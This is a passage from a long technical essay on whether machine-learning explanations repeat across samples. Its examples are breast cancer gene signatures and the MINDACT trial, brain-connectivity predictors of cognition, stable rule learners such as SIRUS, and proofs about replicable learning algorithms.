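| 70-gene list: good outcome | 81 | 34 | 115 |
| 70-gene list: poor outcome | 22 | 158 | 180 |
| Total | 103 | 192 | 295 |

They agree on 239 patients, or 81%. Chance agreement is 53%, so Cohen's kappa is 0.59. Four of the five predictors gave broadly similar results. The fifth, which used the ratio of two genes, failed to predict outcome in this dataset. Fan and colleagues suggest that a predictor with so few genes is more sensitive to technical differences between laboratories. This fits the idea that long lists work by averaging.

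I think Fan and colleagues are right about prediction, although even with 81% agreement, the classification of 56 women depends on which test their doctor orders. Their argument doesn't show which genes matter.

In Kim's results, too, the classifiers' predictions agreed more than their gene lists did. Classifiers trained on 100 patients agreed on 83% of test patients, and those trained on 500 agreed on 96.5%. Shared training patients account for some of this, since groups of 500 overlapped by about 40%. But even the best classifiers were wrong about 35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If their mistakes had been unrelated, two such classifiers would have agreed on only 55% of patients. They were therefore mostly wrong about the same patients, so their agreement is little help in judging how far a doctor should trust them.

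### Comparing methods, with random lists as a baseline

A better method of choosing genes might have produced more stable lists. Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, compared eight methods on four breast cancer datasets. They measured stability with a split-sample check, counting the genes that appeared in the lists from both halves of the data.

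They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who relapsed than to one who didn't. A coin flip scores 0.5. With their best all-round classifier and lists of 100 genes, the results included:

| Method of choosing genes | AUC | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| t-test, which scores each gene separately | 0.66 | The best of the accurate methods |
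| Lasso, which chooses genes jointly | 0.63 | Low |
| Random choice | 0.62 | Chance level |
| Relative entropy, another score for single genes | 0.58 | Above chance |

None of the gene selection methods was significantly more accurate than choosing genes at random. The simple t-test did best overall. When several genes carry the same information, the lasso keeps only some of them, and small differences between samples determine which.

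Relative entropy and a similar score, the Bhattacharyya distance, are real examples of rigid learners. Both were more stable than random choice but less accurate. Haury and colleagues found that the chosen genes had low expression and a few extreme values, and that the choice hardly depended on which patients had relapsed. Someone who checked only stability would have preferred these methods to the lasso.

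The study also supports using separate halves. Gene lists from two halves of one dataset overlapped about as much as lists from different datasets, which suggests that small samples, rather than differences between hospitals, caused most of the instability. Lists from samples that shared most of their patients looked much more stable than they were. Combining lists from many bootstrap samples, a popular remedy, didn't clearly improve the best methods.

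In the same year, a group in Brussels tested gene lists that had nothing to do with cancer, including one for the effect of laughing after a meal and one for social defeat in mice. Both were significantly associated with survival in the 295 Dutch patients. The group then compared 47 published breast cancer lists with random lists of the same length. Of the published lists, 28 were not significantly better than random ones, and 11 did worse than the median random list. Over 90% of random lists with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with survival.

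Cell division seems to explain much of the association between these gene lists and survival. The researchers measured how actively each tumour was growing using the 131 genes whose expression in healthy tissue most closely follows a well-known marker of dividing cells. More than half of the genes on the chip were correlated with this measure. Adjusting for it removed most of the association with survival for both published and random lists.

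A significance test checks whether a list predicts better than no information. Almost any long list passes in this data, so a researcher who wants to show that a particular list is special has to compare it with random lists of the same length.

### Why a predictive gene may not be a cause

Ein-Dor and colleagues warn against the common hope among researchers that the genes on a list will be good drug targets. They recommend searching the whole long list of survival-related genes instead, because the top 70 are just the ones that happened to do best in one sample. Several genes with known roles in cancer fell outside the top 70 in the original training set, such as EZH2 at rank 92 and NRAS at rank 260.

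A larger study would make the ranking stable but would not show whether the genes are causes. With 100,000 patients, the top 70 would be almost the same every time, but they might still be genes that become active as a result of fast growth. Ein-Dor and colleagues also describe how a real cause could be missing from such a list. A gene might control the spread of cancer in one subgroup of patients and do nothing in the rest, so its correlation with outcome across all patients would be modest however large the study was. To find out whether a gene is a cause, researchers have to change its activity and see what happens to the tumour.

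### Testing the 70-gene list in patients

The 70-gene test was still useful. The MINDACT trial enrolled 6,693 women in nine European countries between 2007 and 2011, and assessed each woman's risk using both the test and ordinary clinical criteria. EORTC, which ran the trial, explains in *Long term results from MINDACT trial confirm importance of gene expression signature* (2021) that women at low risk on both measures had no chemotherapy and women at high risk on both received it. When the two measures disagreed, women were randomly assigned to have their treatment based on one or the other.

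The main question was how women with high clinical risk but low risk on the test would do without chemotherapy. After five years, 94.7% of them were alive without distant metastases. The 95% confidence interval was 92.5% to 96.2%, above the 92% threshold the researchers had set, according to *Multigene signatures for early breast cancer in clinical practice*. The rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher among similar women who had chemotherapy. This difference was not significant, but *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* notes that the trial was too small to settle the comparison.

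Longer follow-up showed that age matters. The ASCO Post's *MINDACT at 8.7 Years* gives these figures for the same group of women, with high clinical risk and low risk on the test:

| Age | With chemotherapy | Without chemotherapy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 90.2% | 90.0% | 0.2 points |
| 50 or younger | 93.6% | 88.6% | 5.0 points |

One possible explanation is that chemotherapy helps younger women partly by suppressing their ovaries, which would have little effect after menopause. American guidelines don't recommend using the test to withhold chemotherapy from younger women. *The Role of Nodes and Nodal Assessment in Diagnosis, Treatment and Prediction* reports that NICE, which advises Britain's health service, has not recommended the test at all because of its cost.

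The MINDACT trial tested one fixed gene list, not the learning method that produced it. It did not compare that list with the many others that the same data could have produced, some of which might have worked just as well.

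## Brain scans used to predict behaviour

Neuroscientists use brain scans to predict how well people think, and hope to use the predictions to learn how the brain works. In a typical study, an MRI scanner records activity in several hundred brain regions while people lie in it without doing any task. For every pair of regions, the researchers calculate how closely activity in one follows activity in the other. They call this correlation *functional connectivity*, or the strength of the connection. With 376 regions, there are 376 × 375 / 2 = 70,500 connections.

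A linear model then predicts a person's score on an intelligence test by multiplying the strength of each connection by a weight and adding up the results. A short test can measure the score directly, so the researchers are more interested in the weights, which they read as a map of the connections that matter for intelligence. This map is the explanation, and fitting the model separately on two halves of the data should give similar maps.

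### Comparing the weights from two halves

Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, checked this with data on 958 healthy young adults, whom the Human Connectome Project had scanned for about an hour each. They split 400 of these people, all from different families, into two groups of 200, so that nobody had a relative in the other group. They then fitted the same kind of model to each group and compared the weights. They did this 100 times.

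Their measure of structural overlap is the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC). Researchers usually use it to see how well repeated measurements of the same people agree. Here the connections take the place of the people, and the two halves take the place of the repeated measurements:

ICC = (1 / (N s²)) × Σ (b₁ₙ − b̄)(b₂ₙ − b̄)

N is the number of connections, b₁ₙ and b₂ₙ are the weights of connection n in the two halves, and b̄ and s² are the mean and variance of all 2N weights together. The same quantity can be written as

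ICC = 1 − D / (2s²)

where D is the average squared difference between a connection's two weights. The ICC is therefore 1 if the halves give identical weights, and about 0 if a connection's two weights are no more alike than the weights of two different connections.

Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC is affected by differences in scale. If three connections have weights of 1, 2 and 3 in one half and 2, 4 and 6 in the other, the correlation is 1 but the ICC is 0.125. Tian and Zalesky put both sets of weights on the same scale before calculating the ICC, which makes the two measures equal.

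### Low reliability with 200 people in each half

The table gives average results for ridge regression, a linear model that limits overfitting by keeping the weights small. Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual scores in the other half.

| Predicted from the connections | Accuracy | ICC of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (pattern puzzles) | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Crystallized intelligence (vocabulary) | 0.32 | 0.15 |
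| Overall cognition | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Sex | 0.73 | 0.34 |

The highest ICC for any cognitive measure was 0.25, from kernel ridge regression, which bases its predictions on people with similar connectivity. The lasso, which keeps only some of the connections, never exceeded 0.04. With 400 people in each half, most of the figures improved slightly.

Refitting the lasso and ridge models on the same people gave an ICC above 0.99, so the disagreement between halves came from the data, not from randomness in the fitting. The same connections gave more reliable weights for predicting sex than for predicting cognition, so noisy scans can't be the whole explanation.

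Earlier studies had reported much more consistent weights, but they had mostly compared models from different rounds of cross-validation, which share most of their training cases. When Tian and Zalesky did the same with their own data, the ICC rose above 0.98.

They also found a trade-off between reliability and accuracy. When they divided the brain into 15 large regions instead of 300 small ones, the ICC for cognition rose from below 0.1 to above 0.3, but accuracy fell by 9–45%. Averaging activity over a larger region removes some noise and probably some useful detail. However, a different map with 376 regions gave more reliable weights than the one with 300, so the number of regions was not the only factor.

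Tian and Zalesky suggest that people may solve the same problems with different mental strategies, which involve different brain connections. Several sets of weights could then predict about equally well, and the mix of people in a sample would determine which set the model learned. They can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation with their data, which is that 200 or 400 people are too few.

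### Raw weights and importance scores

Weights can also mislead when read as a map of which connections relate to the behaviour. Suppose the measured strength of one connection equals the test score minus head movement, and the strength of another equals head movement alone. Adding the two gives the exact score, so a perfect model gives both connections a weight of 1. But the second connection is unrelated to the score, and its weight serves only to cancel out the head movement in the first.

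The *Haufe transformation*, published in 2014, replaces each connection's raw weight with an importance score, which is the covariance across the training cases between the connection's strength and the model's predicted score. In the example, if movement is unrelated to the test score, the second connection has an importance score of zero. For a linear model, the importance scores are COV(X)w, where w is the list of raw weights and COV(X) is the table of covariances between connections.

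This also makes the result more repeatable when connections are correlated. Suppose connections A and B each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. As with genes of nearly equal rank, small differences between the halves determine which one the model relies on more.

| | Raw weights (A, B) | Importance scores (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 1, 0 | 1, 0.95 |
| Second half | 0, 1 | 0.95, 1 |

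The models fitted on the two halves make nearly the same predictions and have almost identical importance scores, but their raw weights are completely different. The importance scores are more repeatable partly because the method for computing them doesn't distinguish between correlated connections. The disadvantage is that a connection can get a high score just by being correlated with one that matters.

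In Tian and Zalesky's data, the transformation raised the average ICC of the ridge model for overall cognition from 0.13 to 0.32, and the standard deviation across splits from 0.04 to 0.19. The spread likely grew because many connections vary together from person to person, so the importance scores mostly follow a few broad patterns. Two halves will then agree or disagree equally strongly, depending on whether they assign the same sign to the main pattern.

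### Thousands of children

Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, repeated the check with 5,260 unrelated children from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study in the United States. They predicted 36 measures of behaviour: 16 of cognition, 11 of mental health and 9 of personality traits related to impulsivity. They used 419 brain regions, which gives 87,571 connections between pairs of regions.

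The children came from 21 sites, which the researchers merged into ten clusters so that children from the same site always stayed together. There are 126 ways to divide ten clusters into two groups of five, and they used all of them. Each half had about 2,630 children. These are the average results for the cognitive measures:

| Model | Accuracy | ICC of raw weights | ICC of importance scores |
|---|---|---|---|
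| Kernel ridge regression | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Lasso | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.20 | – | 0.76 |

The importance scores became much more reliable as the number of children increased. The raw weights were unreliable even with the full sample, and were less reliable than importance scores from samples of 200. Chen and colleagues recommend not interpreting raw weights at all.

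The random forest, which averages many decision trees, has no weights, so the researchers also tried a standard measure of importance for forests, based on how much worse the predictions get when they shuffle a connection's values. The same forests gave an ICC of 0.01 with this measure and 0.76 with the other extraction method. The extraction method is part of the learner, and a reliability figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

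Correlations between each connection and each cognitive measure, calculated without any model, had an average ICC of 0.58. By the formula used earlier for gene rankings, this implies that the true correlations have a standard deviation of only about 0.02 across connections. The sampling error of a correlation is about 0.02 with 2,630 people but 0.07 with 200, so with a few hundred people, chance differences between connections are much larger than real ones.

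Importance scores can be fairly repeatable even when the model predicts almost nothing. For personality and mental health, the scores from kernel ridge regression had ICCs of 0.57 and 0.53, which Chen and colleagues call fair. But the accuracy was only 0.07 in both cases, so the predictions accounted for about half a percent of the variation in behaviour.

Across the 36 measures, Chen and colleagues found that reliability increased with accuracy, the opposite of a trade-off. With kernel ridge regression, measures that the model predicted better also had more reliable importance scores (a correlation of 0.78) and more reliable raw weights (0.97). This makes sense because a strong relationship between connections and behaviour is easier to find in both halves and also helps prediction. Across models, reliability and accuracy had no clear relationship. Ridge regression predicted cognition best,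 but kernel ridge regression had more reliable importance scores.

Tian and Zalesky found the trade-off when they changed the number of regions. Chen and colleagues kept that number fixed, so their results don't contradict the earlier finding, but they do show that the trade-off isn't a general rule.

### Why agreement is necessary but not sufficient

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about what reliability can establish. Let f* be the list of correct importance values, which nobody can observe, and f the list a learner estimates from one sample. Let f̄ be the average of f over all possible samples of that size. The error of an estimate splits into two parts:

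f* − f = (f* − f̄) − (f − f̄)

Squaring this, adding up over the connections and averaging over samples gives

E‖f* − f‖² = ‖f* − f̄‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²

The cross term disappears because the deviations f − f̄ average to zero. The first term on the right is the squared *bias*, the error that remains after averaging over every possible sample. (Turney uses "bias" differently, to mean a learner's preference for some rules over others.) The second term is the *variance*, which measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample.

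Now take the estimates f₁ and f₂ from two independent halves. Their difference is

f₁ − f₂ = (f₁ − f̄) − (f₂ − f̄)

The expected squared difference between the rules fitted on the two halves doesn't involve the correct values f*. It is exactly twice the variance, whatever the bias. Comparing the halves can therefore show that the variance is large, and that the expected error is at least as large, but it can't show that the error is small because it gives no information about the bias.

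Suppose researchers predict children's attention problems from two brain connections, and only connection A is really related to attention. The prediction can go wrong because restless children move more in the scanner, and movement increases the measured strength of connection B.

| Connection | Correct importance | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| B | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

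The ICC is 0.92, but both halves rank the irrelevant connection first. Half the squared difference between the two estimates, summed over both connections, gives an estimated variance of 0.0004. The actual squared error averages about 0.16, nearly all of it from bias. Scanning more children would bring the two halves even closer together, but their estimates for B would still be wrong, at about 0.40.

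The argument is about variance, but a low ICC doesn't always mean a large variance, because the ICC compares the variance with the differences between connections. If every connection has a true importance of 0.50 and the estimates vary randomly between 0.49 and 0.51, the error is tiny but the ICC is about zero.

Chen and colleagues also give an example of the reverse, a model that penalises large weights so strongly that all of them shrink to zero. The variance disappears and the bias remains, as with the learner that always returned "no failure". But the ICC would not necessarily show perfect agreement. In ridge regression, the shrinking weights become proportional to each connection's own covariance with the behaviour, so the ICC of the weights approaches the ICC of those covariances.

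### What prediction accuracy adds

Since nobody can measure the bias directly, Chen and colleagues suggest looking at accuracy as well as reliability. For a linear model, they show that

expected squared prediction error = noise variance + E[Δwᵀ COV(X) Δw]

where Δw is the list of differences between the correct and the estimated weights. If the connections are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the last term is simply the expected squared error of the weights, including the bias. Poor predictions can then reveal errors that both halves share. Chen and colleagues think this could be why kernel ridge regression was more reliable than ridge regression for cognition but less accurate: its importance scores may have had more bias.

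Correlated connections weaken the link between a model's accuracy and the errors in its weights. Suppose connections A and B are correlated at 0.95, and a model sets the weight of A too high by 1 and the weight of B too low by 1. The squared error of the weights is 2, but it adds only 0.1 to the prediction error. The squared error of the importance scores is also small, at 0.005. Accuracy is therefore a better guide to errors in importance scores than to errors in raw weights.

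The formula also assumes that other influences on behaviour are unrelated to the connections. Head movement in the invented example violates this assumption. Restless children move in both halves, so a model that relies on connection B will predict attention problems well in the other half too, and both good transfer and high agreement would support the wrong map. Researchers, including both teams, try to prevent this by measuring and correcting for movement, but any remaining effect will probably be similar in the two halves.

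### Longer scans or more people

A research team with a fixed budget can scan more people or scan each person for longer. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, measured how each choice affects accuracy and reliability. They used up to 58 minutes of scans from each of 792 adults in the Human Connectome Project, and up to 20 minutes from each of 2,565 children in the study that Chen and colleagues had used.

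To measure reliability, they divided the adults into ten groups, keeping siblings in the same group to prevent leakage, and put five groups in each half. In each half they calculated how strongly each connection related to a given behaviour, then computed the ICC between the two sets of results. They repeated this with 150 to about 400 adults per half, scan times from 2 to 58 minutes, and 50 random divisions. For the children they again kept sites together and used all 126 divisions, with 200 to about 1,200 children per half. They also ran the whole analysis with importance scores from prediction models.

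More people and longer scans both improved reliability, but beyond about 10 minutes per person, extra scan time helped less than extra people. For accuracy, that point came at about 20 minutes. An earlier conference paper from the same team, *MRI meets economics*, put it at 6 to 10 minutes for reliability.

The formula that Ooi and colleagues derive for accuracy suggests why scan time has a limited effect:

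accuracy ≈ K₀ / √(1 + K₁/N + K₂/(NT))

N is the number of people used to fit the model, T is the scan time per person, and the three constants depend on the behaviour and the data. Longer scans reduce only the last term, which comes from noise in measuring each person's connections. The term K₁/N comes from the limited sample of people. For overall cognition in the adults, 200 people with 14-minute scans gave an accuracy of 0.33. Increasing the number of people to 700 raised it to 0.45, while increasing the scan time to 58 minutes raised it to only 0.40.

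Ooi and colleagues advise researchers to put accuracy ahead of reliability, because a fault in the scanner can produce a pattern that appears in every sample and has no biological meaning. Checking accuracy will expose such a pattern if it is unrelated to behaviour, but not if it helps to predict behaviour, as head movement can.

A test on a different dataset is harder to pass than a test on the other half of the same one. Bijsterbosch's *Balancing sample size and scan duration in functional MRI studies* cites work by Rosenblatt and colleagues in which longer scans improved predictions within a dataset but not in other datasets. Two halves of one dataset usually share scanners, recruitment and processing, so comparing the halves can't show whether a map depends on those factors.

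## Rule lists and small trees designed to come out the same twice

The engineers who lost confidence in Turney's trees needed rules that were short enough to read and that would not change completely with the next batch of records. Researchers have since designed several learners to meet both needs.

Most tree programs, such as C4.5, are greedy. They choose the top question first and never reconsider it, so a near tie between, say, temperature and pressure can change the whole tree. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) cites an observation by Leo Breiman, a pioneer of tree methods, that removing 2–3% of the data can produce quite a different tree.

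These changes compound quickly. Suppose a tree has seven questions on three levels, and each question has a 90% chance of recurring in a second sample if all the questions above it recur. A given question on the bottom level then has a 0.9³ ≈ 73% chance of recurring, and the whole tree has a 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% chance.

Thresholds make exact repetition even harder. Tree-fitting programs usually place a threshold halfway between two observed values, so trees fitted to separate samples will almost never have exactly the same threshold for a continuous measurement.

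### How SIRUS builds a rule list

Bénard and his colleagues, from the aerospace company Safran and French universities, designed SIRUS (Stable and Interpretable Rule Set) for problems like Turney's. It collects the rules that recur across thousands of trees. For yes-or-no outcomes, it works as follows:

1. For each numerical variable, find the nine values that divide the cases into ten equal groups. Allow only these values as thresholds.
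2. Grow several thousand trees, each from a random sample of the cases. At every split, consider only a random third of the variables.
3. Turn each group of cases in each tree into a rule. Its conditions are the answers that lead to the group, and its output is the share of positive outcomes among cases that meet the conditions, or the share among all other cases.
4. Calculate the share of trees that contain each rule, and keep the rules whose share is above a cut-off, p₀.
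5. Drop any rule whose output is a weighted sum of the outputs of more frequent rules. For example, "fare below £10.50" and "fare of £10.50 or more" divide the cases identically, so only one of them stays.
6. To make a prediction, average the outputs of the remaining rules.

A near tie between temperature and pressure does much less damage here. Some trees will split first on temperature and others on pressure, partly because the random choice of variables sometimes leaves one out. The temperature rule and the pressure rule can then both appear often enough to enter the list.

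From records of 887 passengers on the Titanic, SIRUS produced seven rules, including these:

| Condition | Survival if it holds | Survival otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 19% | 74% |
| First or second class | 56% | 24% |
| Female and in first or second class | 95% | 25% |
| Fare below £10.50 | 20% | 50% |

Averaging pulls the predictions towards the middle. A woman in first class with an expensive ticket and no parents or children aboard gets a predicted survival chance of 64%, although 95% of women in the top two classes survived. The study's error measure, 1 − AUC, doesn't reflect this because it is the share of survivor–victim pairs that the rules put in the wrong order. The rules' error was 0.17, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary random forest, which needs about 10,000 operations for each prediction.

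Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020) extend SIRUS to numerical outcomes in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*. They note that nearly all the selected rules have one or two conditions, because longer rules are more sensitive to changes in the data. SIRUS rule lists will therefore rarely include a pattern that depends on three variables together.

### The guarantee for large samples

To compare two lists, Bénard and colleagues use the *Dice index*, which is twice the number of shared rules divided by the total length of both lists:

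Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Two lists of ten rules with six in common have a Dice index of 12/20 = 0.6 and a Jaccard index of 6/14 = 0.43. The two measures always rank pairs of lists in the same order, since Dice = 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index. Neither measure corrects for the overlap expected by chance.

The researchers prove that if SIRUS runs on two independent samples, the probability that it produces the same list twice approaches 1 as the samples grow, so the Dice index approaches 1 too. The proof has four conditions:

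- The number of cases used for each tree grows without limit, but becomes a vanishing share of the whole sample.
- The number of trees grows without limit.
- The variables are continuous and every combination of their values is possible. Each variable's own distribution is smooth enough to have a continuous, bounded density.
- The cut-off p₀ is not exactly equal to the long-run frequency of any rule.

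With enough data, the frequency of each rule settles at a value that depends only on the process that generated the data. Any single case affects few of the trees, and averaging over many trees removes the randomness in how the program grows them. Both lists then contain exactly the rules whose long-run frequencies are above p₀.

The theorem doesn't give the number of cases this takes. Suppose p₀ is 5% and the frequencies vary between samples with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A rule with a long-run frequency of 10% will be in practically every list. But a rule at 6% will be missing from about 16% of lists, and for 27% of pairs of samples it will be in one list but not the other. A gene list with a sharp cut-off has the same problem. Guarantees for a fixed sample size need other learners, which the next section covers.

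The third condition excludes variables such as sex, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to the Titanic list. The theorem also concerns only whether a learner repeats its output, and a learner that always gives the same output meets that standard with any amount of data.

### SIRUS and six rival methods

Bénard and colleagues compared SIRUS with other rule learners on 19 public datasets. They define stability in terms of independent samples, but they measured it with ten-fold cross-validation, taking the average Dice index over all pairs of lists. For this measurement, they gave every method the same restricted thresholds. These are averages of their results across the datasets:

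| Method | How it finds rules | Stability | Error (1 − AUC) | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | Frequent rules in a random forest | 0.73 | 0.13 | 16 |
| BRL | Bayesian search for a short list | 0.66 | 0.19 | 6 |
| CBA | Frequent combinations of conditions | 0.57 | 0.23 | 30 |
| CART | One greedy tree | 0.51 | 0.19 | 9 |
| Node harvest | Weighted rules from a random forest | 0.44 | 0.12 | 30 |
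| RIPPER | Greedy search, one rule at a time | 0.34 | 0.19 | 5 |
| RuleFit | Lasso applied to rules from many trees | 0.32 | 0.11 | 23 |

The BRL figures leave out one dataset. Random forests had an average error of 0.09.

SIRUS had the highest stability on only eight of the datasets, but it never scored below 0.55, while every rival scored 0.21 or less on at least one. RuleFit was slightly more accurate but much less stable. It finds rules in a similar way but then applies the lasso, which selects erratically among correlated rules, as it did among correlated genes. RuleFit can also give different lists in two runs on the same data. SIRUS keeps adding trees until about 95% of the rules would recur in a second run on the same data, so most of its remaining instability comes from the data.

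Greedy trees can be stable. On two datasets, CART produced the same rules in every round of cross-validation, presumably because the best questions were much better than the alternatives. But a stable method can still predict poorly. On a dataset about liver disorders, CBA scored 0.91 for stability, but its error was 0.48, barely better than a coin flip.

The researchers also tried SIRUS on factory data, with 590 measurements for each of 1,567 semiconductor products, 6.6% of which had failed a test. It found six rules with a stability of 0.72 and an error of 0.30, close to the random forest's 0.29. A single CART tree had an error of 0.48. With 590 variables and nine thresholds each, there are 5,310 possible one-condition splits, so two short lists would hardly ever share this many rules by chance.

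### Choosing a tree by its distance from others

Bertsimas and Digalakis still use a single tree but change how they select it. They treat a tree as a set of paths, each with a range of allowed values for every feature and an answer at the end. The distance between two paths is the sum of the differences between their ranges, each measured as a share of the feature's full range, plus a penalty if the answers differ. The distance between two trees is the smallest total distance over all pairings of their paths, plus a penalty for each unpaired path.

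Under this measure, a small shift in a rule's threshold adds only a small distance, whereas the Dice index counts the shifted rule as a different rule. The measure also partly answers Turney's objection that structural measures treat equivalent trees as different. The two equivalent temperature and pressure trees, which had a region stability of only 25%, are separated by about 3% of the maximum distance. That distance remains because one tree has a path for "low temperature" alone and the other has one for "low pressure" alone.

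Their procedure suits a hospital that expects to retrain its model as it records more patients. The researchers grow many trees from part of the training data, then many more from all of it. They score each later tree on its average distance from the earlier trees and its AUC on held-out patients. They discard any tree that another beats on one score and at least matches on the other, which usually leaves about five to choose from.

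In one example, they predicted whether sarcoma, a type of tumour, would return. When they doubled the data, the usual method of choosing a tree switched from a tree with five features to one with two, and the distance between the trees was 11.21% of the maximum. The new procedure chose two trees with the same features. One threshold moved by about 7% of its range, and the distance between the trees was 0.18% of the maximum.

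Across six medical datasets, the most stable of the remaining trees were on average 38% closer to the earlier trees than the most accurate ones, but their average AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.80 for the most accurate. The gain is partly built in, because the researchers picked these trees for being close to the earlier ones and then reported that closeness. The later data also included the earlier data. A stricter test would run the whole procedure on two separate halves of the data and measure the distance between the two chosen trees.

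### Three increasingly strict questions

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALMs, models that predict by adding up one contribution from each feature. A feature can have several curves, and a small tree determines which one applies. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. The 8 a.m. hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

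To see whether these trees were repeatable, the researchers refitted the model five times on each of 24 datasets, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. For each of the 376 features, they checked whether the five fits agreed on whether the feature had a tree, which feature was at the top of that tree, and which features the tree contained.

| What had to match | All five refits agree | At least four agree |
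|---|---|---|
| Whether the feature is split at all | 77% | 90% |
| The feature at the top of its tree | 74% | 87% |
| The features throughout the tree | 71% | 81% |

Thresholds were fairly stable too. Among 88 rules that appeared in at least three refits, the typical spread of the threshold was 0.08 standard deviations of the feature.

The percentages fall surprisingly little as the questions get stricter, partly because most features had no tree and "not split" counts as an answer to all three questions. If, for example, 20 of the 77 percentage points came from features that all five refits split, the drop from 77% to 71% would mean that 30% of those features had trees that didn't match. Figures for the split features alone would be more informative.

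Any two refits also shared three quarters of their cases, because each used 80% of the full dataset. To see how much this matters, suppose two candidate questions are scored by averaging over the cases, and one is ahead by one standard error in the full dataset. If the questions were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by luck about a third of the time.

| Source of the two fits | Cases in common | Chance of choosing different questions |
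|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 89% | 0.3% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 75% | 5% |
| Separate halves | None | 32% |

The two fits in cross-validation usually agree because they share cases that happen to favour the same question. Separate halves also disagree more partly because each contains fewer cases. The CALM results and SIRUS's average of 0.73 would therefore probably be lower in a split-sample check. The CALM researchers also tried 20 bootstrap samples, which lowered the shares by only one to three points, but bootstrap samples of one dataset overlap too.

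### Small trees that imitate a black-box model

Another way to get a stable tree is to fit it to the predictions of a more complex model. Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, train a black-box model such as a random forest on real data, use it to label randomly generated inputs, and fit a small tree to those labelled inputs. Because the model can label any number of inputs, the analyst can reduce the sampling noise in the tree almost without limit.

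Lu and Lee prove that if one threshold is best, the fitted threshold approaches it as the number of inputs, n, grows. They estimate that the gap between the two will be at most 1.5/n of the variable's range about 95% of the time. With 10,000 inputs, that is 0.015% of the range. But if two splits are exactly as good as each other, the choice between them will keep changing no matter how many inputs the analyst adds.

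The method settles one split at a time to stop small changes at the top of the tree from spreading downwards. At each point in the tree, it typically generates 100 fresh sets of inputs and finds the best split for each set. It measures how often each variable is chosen and how much that variable's threshold varies when it is. It then fixes the most common choice and moves down. In a simulation with nine splits, eight used the same variable every time, and the other did so 97% of the time.

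These figures measure stability for one fixed black-box model. Two black-box models trained on the same data can give different trees. Lu and Lee trained a random forest and a support vector machine on 506 records of Boston house prices. In both imitation trees, the share of lower-status residents and the number of rooms were among the three most important variables. The third was air pollution in the tree for the random forest and crime in the tree for the support vector machine.

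A stable tree can also be a poor guide to the model it imitates. Lu and Lee make only the top few splits stable and readable, and leave the details to large subtrees below. The readable splits accounted for 74.5% of the full tree's reduction in error for the random forest, but only 26.3% for the support vector machine, where someone who reads just those splits will miss most of what the tree has captured. Two branches of the support vector machine's tree contained no real houses, because the random inputs included combinations that never occurred in the data.

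A rule list may give the same answers as a forest but use different splits to reach them. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, compared short rule lists with random forests on 14 datasets. SIRUS lists disagreed with the forest in only 5.4% of cases, the best result of the four methods, but only 6.4% of the forest's trees shared even one splitting condition with the list. With Bonasera and Carrizosa's own method, 35.5% of the trees shared a condition with the list, but the list disagreed with the forest in 10.7% of cases. The 6.4% figure for SIRUS may be low partly because the method restricts its thresholds, which would rarely match the forest's exactly.

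To run a split-sample check on an imitation tree, the analyst has to train a separate black-box model on each half of the real data and then build a tree from each model. Two trees that imitate the same model can differ only because of noise that more generated inputs would mostly remove, so comparing them can't show whether a new sample of houses would give the same explanation.

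## Learning algorithms with a proven chance of repeating their answer

SIRUS will give the same rule list twice if the samples are large enough, but its guarantee doesn't include a number of cases. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, define a property that a learner must have at a stated sample size. A learner A is *ρ-replicable* if, for every distribution of cases,

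P[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

S₁ and S₂ are independent samples of n cases from the same distribution, and r is a set of random choices that both runs share. If ρ is 0.05, the two runs must return exactly the same rule at least 95% of the time.

This requirement is much stricter than Turney's stability, which averages the share of inputs on which two rules agree. Two trees that differ on one input in a million agree almost perfectly by Turney's measure but count as a mismatch under this requirement. The requirement also covers every distribution, including those in which two rules are nearly tied. A learner that ignores its data meets the requirement, so researchers always combine it with one on accuracy.

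### Why the two runs share their random choices

Suppose a learner has to decide whether most batches from a factory have low yield. If the true share of low-yield batches is 40%, it should nearly always answer no, and if the share is 60%, it should nearly always answer yes. Its probability of answering yes changes smoothly as the true share rises, so at some share in between, that probability must be exactly 50%. At that share, two independent runs give different answers half the time. More data narrows the range of shares where runs often disagree but can't eliminate it. Letting each run make its own random choices doesn't help either, because the argument depends only on the probability of answering yes.

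Sharing a random choice helps the two runs agree. Each run can compare the share in its own sample with the same cut-off, chosen at random between 40% and 60%. Whatever the true share is, few cut-offs are close enough to it for the runs to disagree.

Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023) prove in *Replicability and stability in learning* that, for many learning tasks, no learner can give the same answer in two runs with probability close to 1 if the runs make their random choices separately. Their results also imply that a replicable learner has to be randomized, except in trivial cases.

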